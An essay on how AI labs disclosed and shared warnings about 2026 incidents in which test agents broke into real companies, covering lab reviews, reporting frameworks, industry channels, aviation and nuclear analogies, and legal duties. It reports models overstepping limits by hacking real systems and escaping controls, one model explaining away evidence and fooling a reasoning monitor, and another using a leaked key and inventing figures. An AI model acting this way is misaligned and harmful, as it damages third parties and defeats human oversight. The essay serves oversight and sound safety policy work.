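On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases and stopped all its hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models could have reached the internet. By Friday, the company had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organisations that its models had broken into, and on Thursday 30 July it published its findings.

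In all three cases Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

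The oldest of these incidents was from April. Anthropic initially reached only two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out without the review, so OpenAI's disclosure helped these companies more than their own security monitoring had.

The review also missed a fourth break-in, from January. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs, and the break-in, in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

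A lab that relies on its models' explanations to find incidents will tend to miss those in which the model has explained the harm away. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other cases but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly said it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this too. Separate monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

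Meta confirmed a similar break-in on 5 August. According to Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, one of Meta's models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after the same kind of configuration error. Google disclosed its own break-ins on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, once by guessing a password and twice by using credentials it found in public repositories. The public accounts show only that Meta and Google heard from the company that ran the tests, though both may also have carried out searches like Anthropic's.

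### Whom to warn first when labs share a contractor

That company was Irregular, an outside firm that builds and runs hacking tests for several labs. It described the break-ins as one issue and said it had told the labs about them in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) and the Business Times both count OpenAI among the four labs. If they mean the Hugging Face breach, this conflicts with OpenAI's report, which describes an internal evaluation and agents that got past its controls. Meta, Google and Anthropic clearly did have the same problem.

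When several labs use the same test environment, a lab that finds a fault there should warn the contractor first. The contractor knows who the other clients are and can disconnect the environment for all of them. It may also have network logs showing which real systems other labs' models reached, whereas each lab sees only its own transcripts. Anthropic stopped its own tests on 23 July but notified Irregular on 27 July, after a weekend. That delay was not unusual by the standards of 2026, but if other labs were still running tests there, their models could have reached real companies during those days.

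When a lab tells the contractor about an incident, it should also contact the victims itself, because the contractor has its own reputation to protect and may have promised its clients confidentiality. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", which was reassuring about the contractor's containment but would have been little comfort to the company that the model hacked. Some victims may need to hear from more than one lab. Anthropic and Google each had a model attack a real firm that shared its name with a fictional target. Neither has named the firm, and it could be the same one.

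The UK's AI Security Institute followed a similar order after one of its tests went wrong. An agent had created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade real people to run malicious code. The institute told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August. GitHub suspended the account and worked with the institute to remove what the agent had left and notify affected users, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*.

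Google informed its three victims and the authorities but not the public, because it felt that the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives Google's reasoning, which was that Gemini had stopped in each case and the safety checks had worked as intended. Google's silence did less harm than it might have, because Anthropic had already described the faulty environment on 30 July. But a model that guesses a password and enters a real company's system before stopping has still broken in, and other labs could have used the case to judge how often models stop by themselves.

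### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew about this but chose not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's reply that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In other cases, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, the company had acknowledged what happened only after outsiders reported it.

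The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* attributes this to OpenAI handling the two events through different internal processes. OpenAI followed an ordinary security playbook for Hugging Face, but the wiki case looked to it like a research finding. Research findings normally wait until someone has written them up, and nobody outside the company expects them by a particular date.

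On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for such cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still do not know and whether it affected anyone outside, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists three tracks:

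| Track | Which cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those needing little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those needing more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex cases, including ones that may require notice to third parties | No fixed limit |

OpenAI can publish before it has finished investigating or fixed the behaviour, which is an improvement on its earlier habit of collecting several cases and releasing them together. That habit could be slow, and the six reports published with the framework appeared between 38 and 114 days after discovery. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 25 May for several of them, 9 July for another and 9 August for the most recent. In one case, a model used a leaked access key without permission and then made up the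 figures it could not find. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) notes that all the cases involved unreleased models or training runs.

The framework sets strict deadlines for small cases but none for the third track, which covers the cases most likely to have hurt someone. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The breach of Australia's Medicare portal presumably would have too. Complex investigations take longer, but a lab can tell victims that an agent has used their credentials before the investigation ends. A separate deadline for notifying victims, starting when the lab first has evidence that its agent entered their systems, would fix most of this problem.

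OpenAI also decides for itself what to publish, and it warned readers not to treat the first six reports as a measure of how often models misbehave. It hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

Later in the autumn the company said it had notified dozens of third parties whose systems its agents had interfered with, and was working through more. It published anonymous summaries and left each organisation to decide whether and when to name itself. This gives victims time to repair a weakness or tell their own customers first. Mackenzie Arnold objects, in remarks relayed in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, that other reporting regimes allow at most about 90 days and hardly ever let the victim decide. The company responsible could also pay or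 pressure a victim to keep quiet. Letting victims decide up to a fixed time limit would keep most of the policy's benefit.

### How long disclosure takes

The most systematic figures on disclosure delays come from Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specialises in AI. By 30 October 2026, its ledger listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

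Manifold is in the AI security business, so it benefits if customers worry about rogue agents. Its 70-day median probably understates the true delay, because the list leaves out incidents that companies have never disclosed and, among recent incidents, favours those disclosed quickly. The October ledger would include an August incident published within a week, but not one published the following January.

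The figure can also make companies look more secretive than they were, because the clock starts with the agent's first action and not with the lab's discovery of it. The cases already described divide up quite differently:

| Case | When it happened | When the lab learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
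| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September |

Anthropic's oldest case in the first group went unnoticed for about three months and then reached the public within a week, so better monitoring would have helped most there. Google's cases went unnoticed for two months or more, and the company then kept them from the public for about seven weeks, so a publication deadline would have made a large difference. A median delay measured from the agent's first action cannot show whether better monitoring or a publication deadline would do more good across all 59 cases.

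The 59 incidents also give little idea of the total. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar added documented cases to the labs' own accounts and estimated that four labs alone had probably had over 80 incidents. According to an Axios report cited in the same Mowshowitz newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents between them. Most may turn out to be trivial, but the labs do not yet know.

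Outsiders find some incidents first. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department site. It also found crude hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada from May and June, but was not confident that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). An outside researcher can see the traces an agent leaves on public websites, but usually needs the lab's logs to establish whose agent it was.

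### Warnings that stop inside a company

In most cases so far, staff failed to see how serious an incident was. Sometimes they do see it, but the company decides not to tell anyone.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated systems flagged conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided not to because it judged that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the shooting. OpenAI later loosened the threshold and said it would refer the same account under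 the new rules.

This warning was about a user, not a model acting on its own, but it went through the same steps. The system flagged the user, staff assessed the case and managers heard the argument for telling the police, but the case did not meet the threshold for a referral. By the cost-loss rule that weather forecasters use, a referral that takes little effort and might prevent several deaths is worth making even at a low probability. But a service with hundreds of millions of users will flag many people who are writing fiction or venting, and sending police to their homes would also do harm. Nobody can say whether a referral in June would have prevented an attack the following February. "Imminent" was still a poor test, because conversations with a chatbot rarely show when somebody means to act, and the police may know things about a person that the company does not.

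Staff who disagree with a decision to stay silent may also worry about the consequences of pursuing the matter. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak says that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

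The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company must be able to protect sensitive information, including details of unrepaired weaknesses and of the organisations its agents have attacked. But outside evaluation depends on employees talking frankly to the evaluator. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) offers anonymous channels and promises not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. An employee who reads that promise after the dismissals may still be unsure whether talking to METR counts as raising a concern or as leaking. The September framework depends on employees flagging cases, so a belief that candour is dangerous, even if mistaken, would mean fewer cases reach the safety teams. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first.

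### Telling at once or investigating first

Hugging Face and OpenAI both announced the breach before they understood it. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. OpenAI, on 21 July, did not say what data its agents had taken or how long they had had access. But Anthropic learned enough from OpenAI's announcement to know what to look for, and found three break-ins within three days. On 5 August OpenAI had still not published its technical report. If it had waited for that report before announcing the breach, Anthropic would probably have started looking at least two weeks later, and the victims of those break-ins would have spent that time unaware that someone else had their credentials.

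Anthropic's experience is the best argument for waiting to disclose. In July it described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that account. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose quickly.

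That mistake could have affected what other labs did. A lab that read the July version would have checked its network connections but had less reason to test whether its own models ignore evidence that a target is real. The error also favoured Anthropic, as one might expect when the company responsible writes the first explanation.

None of this is a reason to delay telling the victims. They needed to know which of their systems the model had entered, when, and which credentials to replace, and Anthropic could read those facts from its logs on 24 July. The claims it later withdrew were about why the model had acted that way. A lab can send the facts immediately, say that the cause is undetermined, and give a date for the next update. It may reasonably wait a little longer to publish if attackers could still exploit a flaw. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-verification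 company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the right delay depends partly on how long repairs take, though he thought 70 days far too long. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, said that the people using the software should often hear before the public does.

Labs reviewing tens of thousands of possible incidents cannot send a notice for every odd log entry. A workable minimum is to check whether the agent entered or changed someone else's real system, and to tell the owner as soon as it seems probable that it did. OpenAI reached that point with Hugging Face about a day after its alert of 19 July. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify its first victims. By that standard, the nine days between finding the false Philadelphia tip and telling the police were too long.

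## Sharing warnings between labs

When one lab has an incident, its competitors are the companies most likely to have the same problem. In July 2026 Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's public announcement, which attackers could read too. Labs can use a private channel to share details that nobody should publish, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important way to improve AI security, after a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the contractor behind the faulty hacking tests. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring Irregular business, but sharing is not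 among those it names.

### From one lab's finding to another's repair

Suppose a lab tests its agents in an environment that a contractor runs and describes as sealed. The lab discovers that the agents can reach the internet from it, and wants to warn its competitors.

The channel needs a rule about who may submit a warning. If only labs can, it will miss what victims and outside researchers know. Hugging Face found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating the July attack, and with access to a shared channel it could have asked every lab at once whether anyone recognised it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a system that lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and sends each report to everyone who needs it. When FLARE-AI was released in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few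 organisations had agreed to receive reports.

Someone then removes what the recipients don't need, which usually includes victims' names, working passwords, personal data and details of how the lab trains its models. It is easy to remove too much. In this example, the other labs need the contractor's name, the dates and the configuration error, but not the transcripts. If the warning is about a new way of getting a model to help with a weapon, they need the exact prompts to test their own models, but not the identity of the customer who wrote them.

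A warning from another lab should go to people who can search logs and change safeguards, and preferably not to people who plan products. The rules must also limit how recipients use it, since a description of how an attack gets past a rival's filter also reveals something about how the filter works.

Finally, the recipients have to act on the warning. This step is the least developed part of the arrangements for AI. A strict channel would require recipients to acknowledge the warning, look for the same fault within a few days and report what they found. Without such a rule, the sender cannot tell whether anyone looked.

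### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel between the labs. In March 2025, it announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope and legal protections. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other firms about some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic was publishing, and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

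The agreement covers three kinds of information. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws" are ways of making a model unsafe, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement's examples are weapons of mass destruction, hacking and model autonomy.

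According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026, recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes. They may improve their threat detection, monitoring, safeguards and evaluations. They may also look for weaknesses in their own systems, plan their response to incidents, do safety research, write internal safety policies, and make their models safer during development, which could include generating training data to close a known safety gap.

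These limits protect intellectual property, but a breach would be hard to detect. A lab that learns exactly how a rival's model carried out a long hacking task could use that information to build a safeguard or to train a model that is better at hacking, and the rival would see only the finished model. Labs therefore have the most reason to withhold information about capabilities of concern, the category that covers most of what went wrong in 2026.

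The limits also help labs comply with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate on matters such as prices and output. A message like "our March release can do this, and we may delay it" mixes a safety warning with a commercial plan. The lab can send the finding, the test that produced it and the safeguard that failed, and leave out the release date. An agreement among several labs to delay their models would be much riskier legally than a warning. The Forum's published documents describe only exchanging and using information.

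Few details of the results are public. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* stated that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. In May it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms. Neither document gives the number of warnings or how long they took to arrive, and neither names a specific case. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces it.

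The best-documented use of the channel is as much commercial as protective. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that trained cheap imitations on the outputs of American models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials reportedly estimated that the copying cost American labs billions of dollars a year. There is also a safety reason to detect imitations, which may lack the original's safeguards. But the case mostly shows that rivals will share information when they are all losing money to the same outsiders. By contrast, a lab that reports a break-in by its own agent exposes itself, while its competitors get most of the benefit.

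### Whether the channel carried warnings in summer 2026

No public evidence shows that members used the confidential channel to warn each other about the problem. In the published accounts, other labs learned of it from OpenAI's announcement or from Irregular, and OpenAI's timeline mentions no notice to those labs like the one OpenAI sent JFrog about JFrog's server software. This is weak evidence that members shared no warnings, because they may have exchanged some through the channel without describing them publicly.

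The agreement may also have been a poor fit for these incidents. Agents that get around their limits plausibly fall under model autonomy, but a contractor's configuration error is harder to place because the fault was in the test environment, not in a model. In March 2025 the Forum also restricted sharing to its members, and neither Irregular nor Hugging Face was a member. In February 2026 it planned a trial of sharing with non-members, but starting with other frontier labs would still have left out contractors and victims.

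A perfect channel for warnings would have saved more time in some cases than in others. If OpenAI had warned other labs on 6 July, when it wrote to JFrog, Anthropic could have started looking 17 days earlier. But OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand what their agents were doing, so they could not have sent such a warning. Anthropic did understand its own case by 24 July, and a notice to the Forum that day would have reached other members six days before Anthropic published. The channel could have saved the most time in Google's case. Google kept its break-ins from the public for about seven weeks, and other labs could have spent that time comparing Gemini's behaviour with that of their own models.

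### SAFE

A second group of companies proposed a broader channel soon after the Hugging Face attack. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* reports that Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July with 37 founding members, including Microsoft. On 4 August the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had more than 120 members by then, and Amazon joined that day, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

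SAFE would take reports from AI developers, companies that deploy agents, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers, with governments as observers. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the main duties. Members would report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near-misses and preserve the prompts, the agent's recorded actions and the credentials it used. A company would still have to report an incident if its model believed it was in a simulation, a rule that clearly covers Anthropic's three July cases.

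The draft also sets deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible; 72 hours for customers whose data was credibly exposed |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual account | 30 days, when appropriate |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days |

If these periods run from discovery, Anthropic's public report in July would itself have met the second deadline, since it appeared on the fourth business day after Anthropic found the incidents. Google would have missed the third deadline by several weeks, unless it successfully argued that publication was not "appropriate". Google saw no need for public disclosure, so that qualification could exempt the very cases the deadline should cover.

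Besides passing on reports, SAFE's staff would look for failures that recur across companies and publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). A lab could run one of these tests without knowing which company's incident prompted it.

The proposal has two large gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, and Google was not among its founders. Their reluctance to join may be partly commercial, because the alliance promotes open models as a foundation of security while these labs sell access to closed ones. In early September, SAFE was still a request for comments on the alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open*.

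The other gap is that SAFE offers no legal safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as leaving regulators and affected parties their legal rights, and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a company preserved for SAFE. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of security firms, which mostly report attacks by others. But for a lab reporting its own agent, SAFE would make reporting riskier without much changing the chance that outsiders find out. The disclosure inequality therefore suggests that SAFE would receive few reports of the worst cases.

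### Legal cover and a federal sharing centre

American companies already exchange warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), most of which serve one sector, such as health care. In July 2025 the White House called for an AI-ISAC, the first for a technology instead of a sector. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, as saying in February 2026 that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and talks were continuing, but he had no completion date. The centre has not publicly launched.

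IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. That makes sense for attacks in which criminals use AI, since banks and hospitals need those warnings and already belong to a centre, but less sense for control incidents, where the evidence is in the logs of a few labs.

The government has other parts of a system for sharing warnings. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents, which also explains what the agency does with reports. Gold Eagle, a newer federal clearinghouse, checks reports of software flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps distribute fixes, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle could have handled the flaw in OpenAI's internal server, but it has no obvious way to handle a report that agents were working together to exploit the flaw.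 *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA had been missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force, although infrastructure operators are used to working with the agency.

Most of this sharing depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Legis1, the act's main protections shield companies that share threat information under it from antitrust liability and from other legal liability for monitoring and sharing, and exempt the information from public disclosure laws. The act lapsed for more than six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run until 2035.

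A legislative staffer cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that sharing would fall by perhaps "80 to 90 percent" if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapsed. That is one person's guess, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* also warns that private exchange may collapse without the act's explicit permissions. Companies have already lost one protection, because the government's new council for talks with infrastructure operators lacks the liability cover that its predecessor gave (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*).

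Even a renewed act would fit AI incidents imperfectly, because Congress wrote it for cyber threats and defences against them. A jailbreak or a stolen password probably qualifies. But a finding that a model ignores evidence that its target is real involves no attacker and no flaw in ordinary software, so a cautious lawyer might advise a lab against sharing it. On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed national standards for AI developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also discussed ways for infrastructure companies to come forward without fear of legal consequences, which labs need at least as much.

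### Pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way of warning TWA's.

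The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system has since received more than two million reports and takes in roughly 100,000 a year.

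A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the person for details. They send back the part of the form that carries the person's name, as proof of reporting, and remove identifying details before adding the account to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

The immunity covers only penalties. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, and it waives the penalty only if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. Reports of crimes and accidents aren't protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached. An injured passenger can also still sue.

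SAFE's designers cite NASA's reporting system as their model, but SAFE combines written accounts with recordings, which aviation mostly keeps separate. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared an agent's logs to a flight recorder. NASA's system relies on people's written accounts, while flight recorders are mainly evidence for accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain them. Pilots can be frank with NASA partly because they aren't handing over the recording. SAFE would ask companies for frank accounts and require them to keep agents' logs, without protecting either.

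A workable compromise would prevent the report a lab writes for the exchange from being used in court, but keep the original logs available to victims and regulators. If sharing the logs protected them too, a lab could hide evidence by submitting it to the exchange.

Hiding who wrote a report is also harder in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people could have written an aviation report. A Forum member reading an anonymous AI incident report knows that it came from one of five other companies, and a mention of the test or the contractor may narrow that to two. An exchange with hundreds of members would hide the source better, though perhaps not for incidents that only a frontier lab could have.

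### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The nuclear industry also once failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer understood the danger, but their warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made the same mistake in March 1979 and partly melted the core.

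Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO analyses events at one plant and sends the lessons to the others. For the most serious events, it makes recommendations and later checks whether each plant has carried them out. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant and grades it. INPO gives the grade to the company's chief executive and does not publish it, but the heads of the other utilities hear how their peers are doing.

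INPO's peer pressure has financial and legal backing. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant. Peer pressure alone had little effect at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors shut after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

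In 2010, INPO's chief executive told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical American reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but that by 2010 it usually had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO was not solely responsible for the drop, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities earn more when their reactors keep running.

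AI labs meet some of the conditions that made these systems work:

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NASA, which cannot punish the reporter | INPO, which the operators fund | The Forum, which its members fund; SAFE would have independent governance |
| Fear that reporters have | Losing a licence | Shutdown, higher premiums | Lawsuits, rivals, bad publicity |
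| Protection | Limited waiver of penalties | Confidential grades | The Forum's private agreement; federal law for cyber threats |
| Rivalry | Airlines rarely compete on safety | Most utilities had regional monopolies in 1979 | Labs compete on the capabilities that cause incidents |
| Pressure to act on a warning | The FAA and employers | Peers, insurer and regulator | Mostly reputation |

Labs do have some advantages in sharing warnings. There are few of them, they often use the same contractors, and their logs record far more than a pilot remembers. They also share the nuclear utilities' main motive for cooperating, because a disaster at one lab could bring restrictions on all of them. But a lab that explains how its agents escaped a test may help a rival build a stronger agent, whereas a utility in 1979 lost nothing by teaching another to run its reactor well.

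The follow-up visit is probably the most useful part of the nuclear model for AI. The Forum could ask each member to state within a set period, such as ten days, whether it had looked for a reported fault and what it had found, and let an outside auditor check a sample of the answers. Insurers could make taking part a condition of cover. These steps would not need a new regulator, although Peach Bottom suggests that a member determined to ignore its peers would still avoid consequences for a long time.

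### Private sharing and the public

A private channel may also help companies keep their problems from the public. A lab could tell its five competitors about a break-in, announce that it had "shared the lessons with industry", and publish nothing. The late disclosures of 2026 make this a realistic concern.

The Forum's list of permitted uses strengthens the objection. All nine uses concern companies' safety and security work, and warning a victim, a regulator or the public is not among them. If a member learned through the channel that a rival's agent had entered a hospital's computers, the published list would not clearly permit the member to tell the hospital. The full agreement may contain an exception, but outsiders cannot check.

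Defenders of confidential reporting reply that companies would not otherwise publish most of this information. A lab with an embarrassing near-miss and no confidential channel will usually tell nobody, and publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Confidential reporting can also lead to publication, as NASA's database shows. INPO supports their case less well, since the public has never seen its grades. That secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC inspects the same nuclear plants and publishes its findings. American AI labs have no equivalent regulator, so a private channel between them needs to be more open than INPO.

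Labs can therefore defend withholding who reported an incident, or details that would help an attacker, more easily than withholding whether incidents happen. The Forum could publish how many warnings it carried each quarter, how long they took to arrive and how many members found the same fault, without exposing any company's secrets. Its rules could state that a private warning never replaces notifying a victim or filing a legally required report. They could also set a deadline for a public account, as SAFE's would, and replace "when appropriate" with a short list of reasons for delay. Under a 30-day limit, Google could have warned the other labs in late July, and the public would have known by the end of August.

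## Legal duties to report incidents to governments

As of December 2026, two laws require frontier labs to report AI incidents to governments: California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Those two state laws define a reportable incident in the same way and set the same deadline for reporting it. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

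| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
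| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, for companies that sign |
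| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems | National authorities | Up to 15 days | Little effect before December 2027 |
| US federal key practices | Nothing; they invite reports of control incidents and near-misses | NIST and the NSA | No fixed period | Voluntary |

### California and New York

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

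- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception

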